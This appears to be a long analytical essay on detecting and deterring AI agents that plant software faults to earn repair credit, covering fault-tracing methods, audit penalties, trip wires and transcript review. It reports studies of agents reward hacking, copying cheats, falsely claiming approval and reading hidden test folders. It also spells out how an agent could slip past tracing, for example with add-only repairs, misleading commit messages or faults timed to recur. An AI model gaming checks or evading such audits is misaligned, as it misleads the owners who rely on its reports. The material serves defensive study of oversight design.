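The number of runs needed to detect planting depends on how often agents cause faults by accident. If planting doubled the rate of self-created repairs in open-source projects from about 3 per 100 merged changes to 6, researchers would need about 750 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an increase from 3 to 4 would take about 5,300. Harder tasks produce more accidents, which make planting harder to detect. If the rate without planting were 30 per 100, detecting a rise to 33 would take about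 3,800 changes in each group. In practice, all these figures are too low, because changes by one agent to one project tend to resemble each other. If an agent planted a fault only once in a thousand runs, no comparison of averages would reveal it, so researchers would also have to read the suspicious cases.

A model that has never earned credit for a planted fault may not try planting one, so the experiment should include models trained on each score. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide a precedent in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They reconstructed 32 real regulations as they stood before officials closed known loopholes, and trained a model to write plans that scored well under them. The prompt never asked for loopholes, but the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes officials later closed, while methods that searched without training found at most 54%. Larger penalties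 slowed the search without stopping it. However, the model only wrote plans, which another model scored, and the training system pushed it to look for new loopholes by banning each one it found. A maintenance agent would have to discover fault-planting without that push and then carry it out in working code.

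## How can a fault be traced to the agent that caused it?

In an experiment, researchers can run every check after every change and see which change broke something. Companies rarely test that thoroughly, so they usually start from a repair and work backwards to the change that made it necessary. Then they have to find out which agent made that change. Most of the evidence is in version control, the software that stores each saved change to a project (a commit).

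### From a repair back to its cause

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, introduced the standard method, which researchers now call SZZ after their initials. Suppose the web shop calculates discounts with these five lines:

| Line | Code | Last changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def total(prices, code):` | Monday, a developer |
| 2 | `rate = RATES[code]` | Monday, a developer |
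| 3 | `full = sum(prices)` | Thursday, agent A |
| 4 | `price = full - rate` | Tuesday, agent B |
| 5 | `return price` | Monday, a developer |

Line 4 is wrong. A 10% discount has a rate of 0.1, so the customer gets ten cents off instead of a tenth of the price. A customer reports this on Wednesday as bug 812. On Friday agent B changes line 4 to multiply by `1 - rate`, and also rounds the sum in line 3. SZZ takes four steps:

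1. Find the repair. The program searches commit messages for bug numbers and words such as "fixed", and compares them with the bug tracker. Friday's message is "Fixed bug 812".
2. List the lines that the repair changed or deleted, here lines 3 and 4.
3. Look up which earlier commit last touched each line. Line 3 leads to Thursday's commit and line 4 to Tuesday's.
4. Discard commits made after the bug report. Thursday's commit can't have caused Wednesday's complaint, so only Tuesday's remains.

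Agent B has therefore repaired its own fault. Step 4 makes an exception for a late commit that was itself a repair, because a failed first repair may be why a second was needed. The exception is useful here because botched repairs are one way that agents create work for themselves.

People also introduce faults when they fix bugs. When Śliwerski and his co-authors applied the method to the programming tool Eclipse, 23.7% of changes that fixed a bug led to a later fix, compared with 8.1% of other changes. In Mozilla the difference was much smaller, 45.2% against 38.1%. Tracing a fault to an earlier repair is therefore not evidence that an agent introduced it on purpose.

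### Missing code and tidied code

Now suppose the shop crashes whenever a customer enters an expired code, because line 2 looks the code up without checking that it exists. The repair adds a check above line 2 but changes no existing lines, so SZZ has no altered line to trace and finds no cause.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that 17.47% of bug fixes in the Linux kernel removed no lines. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 279 small artificial histories. None found the right answer in any of the 17 histories about omitted or deleted code.

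If the owner used this method to penalize agents for faults, an agent could leave out checks without penalty and earn points for adding them later. It could also choose repairs that SZZ can't trace. For example, Agent B could leave the faulty line 4 in place and insert a line beneath it that overwrites the price. Customers would see the same result, but SZZ would have no altered line to trace back to Tuesday.

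Harmless tidying causes the opposite mistake. If a developer had adjusted the spacing in line 4 on Wednesday morning, before the complaint, version control would list the developer as the last person to change it, and basic SZZ would identify that commit as the cause. Later variants skip changes to spacing and comments. Another remedy is to rewrite the history with one word or symbol per line, so that changes in spacing disappear. In tests by Higo and colleagues, this solved 31 histories that the ordinary version got wrong, but failed on 23 that the ordinary version got right. One of the new failures came from a repair that changed `return locked` to `return !locked`. In the rewritten history, this repair only adds a line containing `!`, so there is again no old line to look up.

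The cause can also be in a different file from the repair. In more than 13% of the kernel cases, the faulty commit and its repair had no file in common. In one case, a developer changed a constant used by several files, so each file had to convert the units, but the developer missed one. The repair changed only that file.

### How accurate is the tracing?

Anyone who penalizes agents for faults needs to know the tracing method's precision, which is the share of commits it identifies that really caused the fault, and its recall, which is the share of real causes it finds. Since 2013, Linux kernel developers have recorded in many of their fixes which commit caused the bug. Lyu and colleagues used 76,046 of these pairs of fixes and causes to test six versions of SZZ, an algorithm for finding the commits that caused a bug. All six had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60.

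Language models have improved on this considerably. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) uses a model to choose suspicious lines and judge the candidate commits. Risse and Böhme gave Claude Code the history of every file the repair touched and let it search (*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, 2026). Kondo, Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code the whole project and no instructions on how to search (*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, 2026).

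| Test set | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Linux fixes | SZZ | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| | LLM4SZZ | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| | Claude Code, file histories | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 243 Apache fixes | SZZ | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| | LLM4SZZ | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| | Claude Code, file histories | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 79 Java fixes | SZZ | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| | Claude Code, whole project | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others, because Kondo and colleagues pooled all the accusations while Risse and Böhme averaged over fixes. Pooling penalizes a method more heavily for naming many suspects for one fault.

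The agents find the commit that caused a fault by searching for a short piece of text. One kernel repair only added a check before a function call, so SZZ had nothing to trace. Claude Code searched for the function's name and found the commit that had introduced it. On 100 recent kernel fixes, made after the model's training data ended, it was right 87 times. Four of the 13 errors occurred because the agent never saw the cause, which was in a file the repair hadn't touched. Tracing cost about 17 cents per fix in the Java experiment.

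Even so, an owner would wrongly blame many commits. On the Java fixes, basic SZZ flagged 186 commits, 134 of them wrongly. Claude Code flagged about 80 in each run, about 19 of them wrongly. Missed causes would also leave a reason to plant faults. If the owner traced 80% of the planted faults in the web shop, the planting agent would still score 2.8 on average, against 2 for the honest agent.

All of these tests used faults that nobody had tried to hide. An agent that expects an audit could write misleading commit messages, and Claude Code usually read those first when tracing a fault. When Kondo and colleagues deleted every message, though, its combined score for precision and recall fell only from 0.771 to 0.751, although it ran a third more commands. An auditor could therefore withhold the messages, or trace each fault with and without them and look more closely when the results differ.

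Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key. The Java cases come from *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021), which collected fixes in which developers had named the commit that caused the bug. Claude Code disagreed with the developers at least once on 22 of the 79 cases. Kondo and colleagues reviewed these and found that Claude was wrong in six, the developers were wrong in seven, and the other nine had no single clear answer. After correcting or removing such cases, they measured a combined score of 0.938. That score is probably too high, because they reviewed only the cases where Claude disagreed with the developers and would have missed any where both were wrong.

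In four of the unclear cases, one commit contained a hidden flaw and a later one exposed it by using the code differently. Researchers don't agree on which to blame. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSZZ*, tell their tracing agent not to count a commit that only triggers an existing bug. Higo and colleagues count every commit that the failure depended on. An owner who penalizes agents for faults would have to choose a rule in advance, and agents would then have a reason to avoid blame under that rule.

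### Running the test on old versions

If the owner has a test that fails because of the fault, running it on older versions gives stronger evidence than reading them. Suppose the test passed at the start of the month and fails now, 40 commits later. Using a method called bisection, the owner runs it on the version after the 20th commit to see whether the fault was already present. Each run halves the number of commits that could have introduced the fault, so at most six runs find the first failing version. For n commits, the maximum is log₂ n, rounded up.

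In *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) simulated such searches over the full histories of the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database. The searches took 17.1 runs on average. Each run can require rebuilding a large program with tools that suit the version's age. At half an hour per run, an average search would take more than eight hours.

The search can be shorter because most causes are recent. Half of them lay in the latest 0.69% of the project's history, and a search that tried the likeliest stretches first needed only 12.7 runs. This method does worse on old faults. It took 21 runs instead of 17 to find a GCC bug reported in 2020 that had been there since 2013.

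Bisection needs an earlier version that passes the test, and a new feature may not have one. If agent B had written the whole discount function on Tuesday without the check for expired codes, the test would fail on every earlier version too, because the function didn't exist. Running tests then shows only that the fault was present after the commit. Patel and colleagues used this weaker check, along with a model's judgement, to confirm the candidate causes that SZZ found for Foresight-SWE.

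The method also assumes that once the fault appears, it stays until the final repair. If an agent broke the discount, repaired it and broke it again, the search would find only one of the two breakages. An audit for planted faults would have to test every version in the suspicious period, which would take far more test runs.

Bisection finds the commit that made the test fail, which isn't always the one that introduced the flaw. In the four cases of hidden flaws, the test passed just before the later commit and failed just after it. Agent B could exploit this by adding a faulty function that nothing uses yet. If agent A calls the function a week later, the test first fails at agent A's commit. The line history would still show that agent B wrote the function, so it makes sense to use both methods and have a person examine the cases where the results differ.

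Flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, can send the search the wrong way. If a test fails at random one time in twenty and a search runs it on eight healthy versions, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Counting a failure only when three runs in a row fail would reduce that to about 0.1%, if the random failures are independent. *What Made This Test Flake?* (2022) cites older figures from Google, where flakiness accounted for more than 90% of switches between passing and failing. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's response, a search that weighs each result by how reliable the test is and how likely each commit was to contain the bug. In a study of more than 13,000 test failures, it found the faulty commits more accurately than ordinary bisection with reruns.

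### Which agent wrote the commit?

Version control lists an author for each commit, but this only identifies the account that saved it. Several agents may share one account, and a developer may save an agent's work under her own name, sometimes after correcting part of it. When a project combines a series of commits into one before accepting them, the names of the separate authors can be lost.

Some coding agents, including Claude Code, add a label to the commit message that names them as co-author. The label covers the whole commit, so it can't show which lines of code the agent wrote. Users can also turn it off, so a study that relies on such labels will count unlabeled agent work as human.

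Agent Trace, a draft standard that Cursor published in early 2026, supports more detailed records. For each range of lines in a file, a record can list the author as human, AI, mixed or unknown, identify the model, and link to the conversation that produced the code. To find out who wrote a line, a reader looks up the commit that last touched it and then opens the record for that commit. Because this relies on the line history, a developer who only changed a line's spacing can still be blamed for a calculation the agent wrote. If the author is listed as "mixed", the owner would need both the agent's original patch and the version the developer saved to tell who made the mistake.

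The records also have to identify who benefits from the repair. If a vendor earns money for each fix, all of its agents should be treated as one agent. If the concern is a habit that a model learned in training, the model version matters more than the product name. A record that includes the vendor, product, model version and session covers both cases.

When several agents contribute to one fault, blaming only one may be wrong. The tracing agent in *AgentSZZ* tends to name only one commit, and its recall was 0.45 on the Apache projects, where faults had about one and a half causes on average. Suppose one agent changes discount rates from fractions to percentages, and another writes code that still expects fractions. Each change works without the other, but together they cause a fault. The owner could split the penalty between the two agents, but an agent could then reduce its share by involving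 others.

### Faults in running systems

Faults caused by operations agents are harder to trace, because many of these agents' actions never become commits. An agent may restart a service, change a setting by hand or move traffic between machines. Higo and colleagues include faults in configuration files among their artificial histories, and note that the research they surveyed doesn't explicitly address such faults. The tracing methods above also start from a finished repair. Risse and Böhme leave open whether an agent could find the cause from an alert instead.

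Blaming the last change before an alert can implicate the wrong agent, because a fault may take days to trigger the alert. For example, a release on Monday might introduce a memory leak that fills the memory on Friday, ten minutes after another agent has changed the colour of a button. The agent that changed the button would then be blamed for the leak. This approach also misses faults that need two conditions at once, such as a short time limit that does no harm until a busy evening.

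An investigator can do the equivalent of bisection by copying the system, undoing one suspected change and replaying the same traffic. The copy must run long enough for the leak to show. Undoing the trigger also doesn't always end the failure. In SREGym's hotel-booking problem, an investigator who only ended the shortage of processing power would see no improvement and wrongly rule out the shortage as the trigger. The investigator therefore has to run the copy twice from a healthy state, once with the suspected change and once without it.

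None of this is possible unless somebody has recorded what changed. The log needs enough detail to rebuild the system as it was before each action. For one of the nightly restarts, it might contain the following:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Time, from a clock the agent can't set | 3 June, 02:14:07 |
| Identity | Operations agent, model version, session 4471, on-call team's account |
| Reason for acting | Alert 9920, checkout memory above 90% |
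| Exact action and target | Restart checkout service, release 214 |
| State before and after | Memory 91%, then 12% |
| Result | Service healthy, 43 customer requests failed |
| Credit | Alert 9920 counted as resolved |

The log should record which of an agent's repairs earned points, because an auditor can't tell otherwise. This entry is easy to forget, since engineers don't need it to repair anything. The log should also cover changes to tests and alarm limits, as well as failed or reversed actions, which may leave no trace in the final state. The agent must not be able to edit the log, so the systems that carry out its commands should write the entries.

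Owners may need these records for years. Lieret and colleagues report that the faulty lines in SWE-sweep had stood unchanged for a median of 481 days when agents received the code, and that the developers' fix came a median of 293 days later. Their sample favours long-lived bugs because they looked for moments when many bugs existed at once. A planted fault would probably surface sooner, since the agent earns nothing until someone notices it.

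### A check that needs no culprit

An owner can also watch for self-created work without tracing individual faults, for example by tracking the rework rate. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, defines this as the share of deployments (new versions put into use) that were unplanned and happened because of an incident in production.

Suppose the web shop makes 20 planned deployments a week. The honest agent adds two unplanned repairs, so the rework rate is 2 out of 22, or 9%. The planting agent adds four deployments that break something and presents them as planned work. It also adds six repairs, so its rate is 6 out of 30, or 20%. Its per-fix score rises along with its rework rate, which should prompt the owner to ask where the extra repairs come from.

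The rate can't show whether the agent is planting faults, because careless work, a colleague's bad release, or customers reporting more problems can raise it just as much. It also leaves out the nightly restarts, because restarting a service deploys nothing. Comparing similar projects with and without the agent would rule out some of these explanations, especially if the owner assigns the agent at random.

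An agent scored on its rework rate could lower it without improving anything, by including repairs in planned releases or splitting ordinary work into smaller deployments. If the planting agent split its 24 supposedly planned deployments into 60, its rate would fall from 20% to 9%, the same as the honest agent's, but customers would meet just as many faults. The owner should also look at the number of unplanned repairs, because splitting other work doesn't change it.

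## Which audits and scoring rules remove the incentive?

A tracing method that misses most planted faults can still make planting unprofitable if the owner charges enough for the ones it finds. Suppose the web shop's owner audits some of the agent's repairs at random. Each repair still earns one point, but the owner deducts k points whenever an audit traces the repaired fault to the agent. If that happens with probability p, a planted fault earns the agent on average

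1 − pk

points, so planting stops paying when pk exceeds 1. With p = 0.25, the charge must be more than 4 points. Merely cancelling the credit is a charge of 1, which leaves the planting agent with 5 points a week against the honest agent's 2. A charge of 5 brings the planting agent down to 1.

The value of p depends on how many repairs the owner audits and how often an audit finds the cause. Repeating audits can raise it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the defects in those. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given defect in one audit and a 69% chance over three. For planted faults, 69% is too high, because some faults escape every audit for the same reason. For example, a tracing method that can't handle repairs that only add code will miss the same fault each time.

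The inequality comes from the economics of crime. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) measures deterrence as the probability of punishment times its size, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a guaranteed $100 fine. People only partly follow this rule. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied how closely a telemarketing company monitored its employees. Many employees behaved roughly as rational cheaters would, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes in monitoring.

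### Why the largest penalty is not the best

If only the product pk matters, the owner could audit one repair in a thousand and charge 2,000 points. The trouble is that audits also blame the wrong agent. Let q be the probability that an honest repair leads to a false charge. An honest repair then earns 1 − qk, so k has to lie between two limits:

1/p < k < 1/q

If a fix earns 1 point and an audit flags repairs of planted bugs with probability p = 0.25 and honest repairs with probability q = 0.05, any charge between 4 and 20 points per flag makes planting unprofitable and leaves honest repairs worth doing. An honest repair earns 0.75 points on average when the charge is 5 points, and nothing when it is 20. If q is as high as p, no charge can deter planting and still leave honest repairs worth doing.

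Audits that wrongly charge honest repairs can make planting faults more attractive. An agent facing hard faults might be able to repair two real faults in ten actions, or plant and repair five. If each repair earns 1 point and each planted fault has a p = 0.25 chance of being caught and charged 3 points, the five planted faults earn 1.25 points on average, less than the 2 points for honest work. If audits also wrongly charge 15% of honest repairs, honest work earns only 1.10 points, less than planting. Stigler makes the same point about courts, arguing that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the advantage of obeying the law.

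A high charge also discourages useful work that might go wrong, since tracing shows who caused a fault but not why. Suppose that replacing the leaky checkout service earns 1 point and has a 30% chance of causing a fault, which the agent would then repair for another point. With p = 0.25, the job is worth 0.93 points on average at a charge of 5, but −0.2 points at a charge of 20, so the agent would then score better by leaving the leak alone.

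Better tracing is therefore better than a bigger penalty, even when both deter planting equally. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies people who fake credentials to pass an automated test, finds that behaviour depends only on the product of the detection probability and the penalty, but that mixes with the same product are not equally good for everyone. In the web shop, doubling p to 0.5 lets the owner halve the penalty from 5 points to 2.5. If q stays at 0.05, an honest repair then earns 0.88 points instead of 0.75.

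The penalty should also grow with the credit the agent earns from a planted fault. If one fault sets off ten alerts and each earns a point, a single penalty of 5 points still leaves an average gain of 8.75. Stigler gives the example of a thief who would lose his hand for stealing five dollars and so might as well steal five thousand. The owner can avoid this by deducting k points for every credited repair or alert that the fault produced.

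### Choosing what to audit

An agent that plants faults often will probably get caught at least once. If p = 0.25 and each audit is independent, the chance of tracing at least one of ten planted faults is 94%. Once one is traced, the owner can audit everything else the agent did. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the agent's other work is the right place to look. Three models played series of ten word games with the answer in a hidden file they could reach. Once a model had read the file in one game, it almost always did so again in later ones.

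Which repairs are audited should not depend on the agent's own account of its work. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied a parallel case, in which five language models reported which factors had influenced their answers. When audits concentrated on the factors a model reported, the models tended to leave out more of the factors that had mattered. In a simulation with a perfectly rational agent, giving every factor a minimum chance of audit, whatever the agent reported, restored honest reports. For the web shop, this means auditing some repairs at random even when the agent describes them as routine.

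The owner can lower the necessary charge further by paying only for audited repairs. Suppose she audits half of all repairs and half of those audits find the cause, so p = 0.25. If every repair earns a point by default, the charge must exceed 4 points. If unaudited repairs earn nothing, the necessary charge depends only on how often an audit finds the cause, and it need only exceed 2 points. She can double the value of each point so that honest agents earn as much as before. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar approach to training, in which an agent sees its true reward only occasionally but has to maximise it throughout. They argue that such an agent would avoid hiding a mess, since hiding it would not improve the true reward.

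### Will the auditor keep auditing?

So far p has been fixed, but an auditor who finds nothing may stop looking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this as a game between a solver, which can misbehave, and an auditor, which chooses how often to check. In a simple version, the solver gains G by misbehaving and loses L if an audit catches it. The auditor earns C for a catch and pays c for every audit. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour when

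share of work audited = G/L

share of honest work = (C − c)/C

With G = 1, L = 5, C = 4 and c = 1, the auditor checks 20% of the work and the solver is honest 75% of the time. Doubling the penalty L to 10 cuts audits to 10% of the work, but the solver is still honest 75% of the time. The solver's honesty depends on the auditor's rewards, because the auditor checks less once misbehaviour becomes rare enough.

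Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning agents may never settle at this balance. They trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, one to write Python programs or decline, and the other to write tests that exposed bugs. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the two copies. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all attempts, partly because the model declined more often. Under fixed rewards, they stayed near 60%. On a separate benchmark, the model trained with changing rewards gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer tasks. Each method had only one training run, and the copy that wrote programs could not plant faults.

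A simpler remedy is for the owner to commit to an audit rate in advance and keep to it even after months in which audits find no planted faults. She should also avoid rewarding the auditor for each planted fault it reports, since it could then gain by making false accusations or by planting faults in another agent's name. Stigler noticed something similar in the US Federal Trade Commission, which justified its budget by reporting 12,625 plant inspections and 213 settled cases over the labelling of furs and textiles. Those counts did not show whether labels had become more accurate.

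### Four ways to change the score

An agent gains by planting faults when it can influence faults, gets credit for repairing them, has a score that covers both the breakage and the repair, and is not traced as the source. The table compares four rules in the ordinary week, when two faults arise on their own and the planting agent adds four. It assumes p is 0.25 and audits never blame the wrong agent.

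| Rule | Honest agent | Planting agent | How an agent can still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | 2 | 2 | Hide faults, or plant them before the opening count |
| Charge of 5 for each traced fault | 2 | 1 | Plant faults that are hard to trace |
| Credit after 30 days, lost if the fault returns | 2 | 6 | Plant a new fault each time |
| Cap of 2 points a week | 2 | 2 | Plant faults in quiet weeks |

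A net score needs no tracing, but it works only if the scoring period covers both the breakage and the repair. Covering both is also one of the conditions for planting problems under a per-fix score, so shortening the period can protect against planting under a per-fix score but allow it under a net score. A potential-based reward also needs no tracing and works only if it covers both events.

The penalty for traced faults offsets the agent's chance of escaping tracing, and the audit inequality shows how large the penalty must be. An agent can still lower p, the probability that a fault is traced to it, by creating faults that the tracing method misses.

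Delayed credit removes the reward for bad repairs, which reduces the agent's influence over future faults. An agent that restarts the leaking checkout service every night would earn nothing, since the alert returns within a day. But this rule does little to deter an agent from planting faults. The agent can repair a planted fault perfectly by restoring the original line, so it is more likely to keep that credit than the credit for a difficult real repair. If a fifth of real repairs fail within 30 days, repairing a real fault earns 0.8 points on average, while repairing a planted one earns 1. An agent could also time a fault to return on day 31, much as David Tinley postponed the date in his spreadsheets.

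A cap limits how much an agent can gain from planting faults, but leaves all four conditions in place. In a week with no real faults, the planting agent still earns 2 while the honest agent earns nothing. In a week with five real faults, either agent can stop after two repairs without losing any reward. Amodei and colleagues suggest capping as a defence against extreme strategies, but note that it wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes, and that designers may have to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step.

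The four rules have different weaknesses, so some combinations are better than any single rule. For example, adding a charge for traced faults to a net score would cover faults planted before the opening count, if audits can reach back that far. No combination of the four deals with hidden faults unless somebody checks the software independently of the agent.

### Giving each job to a different agent

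Businesses prevent some kinds of fraud by dividing a job, so that the person who approves a payment can't also collect it. In the web shop, one agent could write code, another report faults, a third repair them and a fourth verify the repairs. The agent that breaks something would then get no credit for the repair.

Barring agents from repairing their own code may be impractical, because the agent that wrote the code is often well placed to repair it. Assigning repairs at random achieves much of the same effect. If ten agents with separate rewards share the repairs at random, an agent that plants a fault has a one in ten chance of being assigned to repair it. If a repair earns one point, planting a fault gains an average of 0.1 − pk points, where k is the charge and p is the chance that it applies. With p = 0.25, the charge need only exceed 0.4 points instead of 4, which would barely affect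 honest agents. This protection disappears if all ten agents belong to one vendor that collects the credit, or if they agree to plant faults for one another.

Separation also requires a record that the agents can't falsify. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the study of 8,600 real sessions, reports agents falsely claiming approval, so the system that merges the code should collect the decision directly from the reviewer.

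### Can a verifier stop bad habits from spreading?

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when agents can see each other's graded work. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only a program written to cheat could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working alone rarely cheated, with a rate of 7% in the first experiment. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

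In one experiment, a separate reviewing agent kept out nearly all cheats but did not deter other agents from trying. It read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record cheated too, although almost every record marked it as rejected. They may have learned a working method from the record.

Seeing a teammate punished also had a limited effect. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. This is a reason not to assume that agents will respond to penalties as the audit inequality predicts, but it doesn't test the inequality, because the line gave neither the size of the penalty nor the chance of an audit.

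The timing of the warning mattered more. When an honest teammate posted it while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record also seems sensible, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

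Starting a new session reduced the spread of cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time when they continued the same conversation. New agents given only the first agent's notes did so 39% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a buyer can't rely on the brand.

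### Who is responsible for the whole system?

Dividing work can create accidental faults while it prevents planted ones, because it may leave no one checking whether the parts work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. The agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both.

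To save money, teams of agents wrote software that missed more sepsis cases than software written by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most 5 for two other Claude models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed cases or try to fix them. In a statistical analysis across the models, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage.

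Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a reviewer to each programmer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when they told the reviewers to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave similar results, though with Opus 4.6 the remedy closed only part of the gap.

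Under this remedy, a safety lead who can change any file and earns a point per repair could plant faults and then earn points for fixing them, which separating those powers was meant to prevent. The owner could instead score the lead on how well the whole system serves customers, perhaps with a penalty for every minute each fault lasts, and give no points for repairs. None of the agents in these teams earned credit for repairs, so the experiments don't show whether that would work.

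### Trip wires

Amodei and colleagues propose trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers introduce on purpose and monitor so they can stop an agent as soon as it exploits one. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) built similar trip wires into 89 computing tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and logged every attempt to open those files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent tried to open them.

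| Model | No warning | General warning against shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 |

The log proves that an agent opened the files, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, but it said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. In another run, GLM-5.2 obeyed the instruction not to read the folder's contents but ran the programs inside it. An agent that leaves the folder alone may still cheat elsewhere. Roth and colleagues also tried four of the models on a benchmark with contradictory tests. Of those four, GLM-5.2 opened the folder most often but cheated least on that benchmark.

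To catch planting, the owner could use a different kind of trip wire, a decoy component in the shop that works perfectly, that no customer uses and that only the agent can edit. Any new fault in the decoy's code would come from the agent. If the decoy is indistinguishable from nine real components and the agent chooses its targets at random, the decoy alone gives p = 0.1, so the charge must be more than 10 points. A large charge is less dangerous to honest agents here because the audit can't blame them for someone else's faults, though they could still be charged for accidents. Amodei and colleagues warn that a capable agent could recognise a trip wire and do harm where nobody is watching, and a component without customers might be easy to recognise.

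### Seeded faults and similar services

The audit inequality is useful only if the owner knows p and q. She can estimate them with seeded faults, which she introduces herself so that she knows their origin. Suppose she makes a private copy of the shop and inserts 40 faults under the agent's account and 40 under other accounts. The audit correctly traces 30 of the first group to the agent and wrongly attributes 2 of the second group to it. If she audits every repair, the estimates are p = 0.75 and q = 0.05. With samples this small, p could plausibly be as low as 0.60 and q as high as 0.17, so a cautious owner would choose a charge between 1.7 and about 6 points.

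Tests with seeded faults will overestimate p if those faults are easier to trace than the ones an agent would plant. The owner could ask another model to write some that are hard to trace, since self-play already trains models to write difficult bugs. She could also score the auditor on seeded faults, which would reward it for accuracy without making its score depend on finding real ones.

Comparing services with and without the agent avoids tracing altogether. Suppose the owner runs twenty similar shops, each with two faults a week, and assigns the agent to ten of them at random. During the holiday season, the shops without the agent rise to three faults a week and those with it rise to seven. The agent's effect is then

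(7 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 4

extra faults a week in each shop. This total includes accidental faults as well as planted ones, but it also includes faults that no audit could trace. Amodei and colleagues suggest a related comparison, between what happens under the agent and what would have happened if it had been passive. They note that a passive baseline can be hard to define, since an agent that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. Real shops without the agent avoid that difficulty.

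The owner has to count faults the same way in every shop. Otherwise, an agent that reports problems nobody notices in the other shops will seem to cause more of them. She should also keep the comparison out of the agent's score if the agent can affect the other shops. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes an experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers in which paying people according to their rank raised productivity but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. An agent scored against the other shops could improve its standing by breaking a database that only they use.

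### Reading what the agent did

Besides examining faults and scores, an auditor can read transcripts, the records of an agent's messages and commands. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used this method to search its own benchmark runs for cheating. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each transcript along with a list of known tricks, examples of what did and did not count as cheating, the run's score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and an average of at least 5 counted as a detection. People then checked the cases in which cheating had apparently succeeded.

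Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. CAISI found that, of 498 coding tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, and o3 looked up a newer version of the software for two. On a security benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a particular weakness but overwhelmed it with endless random data instead. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

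Rare cheating is easy to miss in a small sample. A person who read 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts at random would have a 59% chance of seeing none of the five cases of cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends using models to screen the transcripts and people to check what they find. CAISI's reviewing models flagged too much at first, so it refined their instructions. False alarms fell when it told the models the intended solution and gave the tested agents clearer rules. Where cheating is common, CAISI suggests that a reviewing model could automatically mark attempts that involve cheating as failures. This would remove the credit for cheating but add no further penalty.

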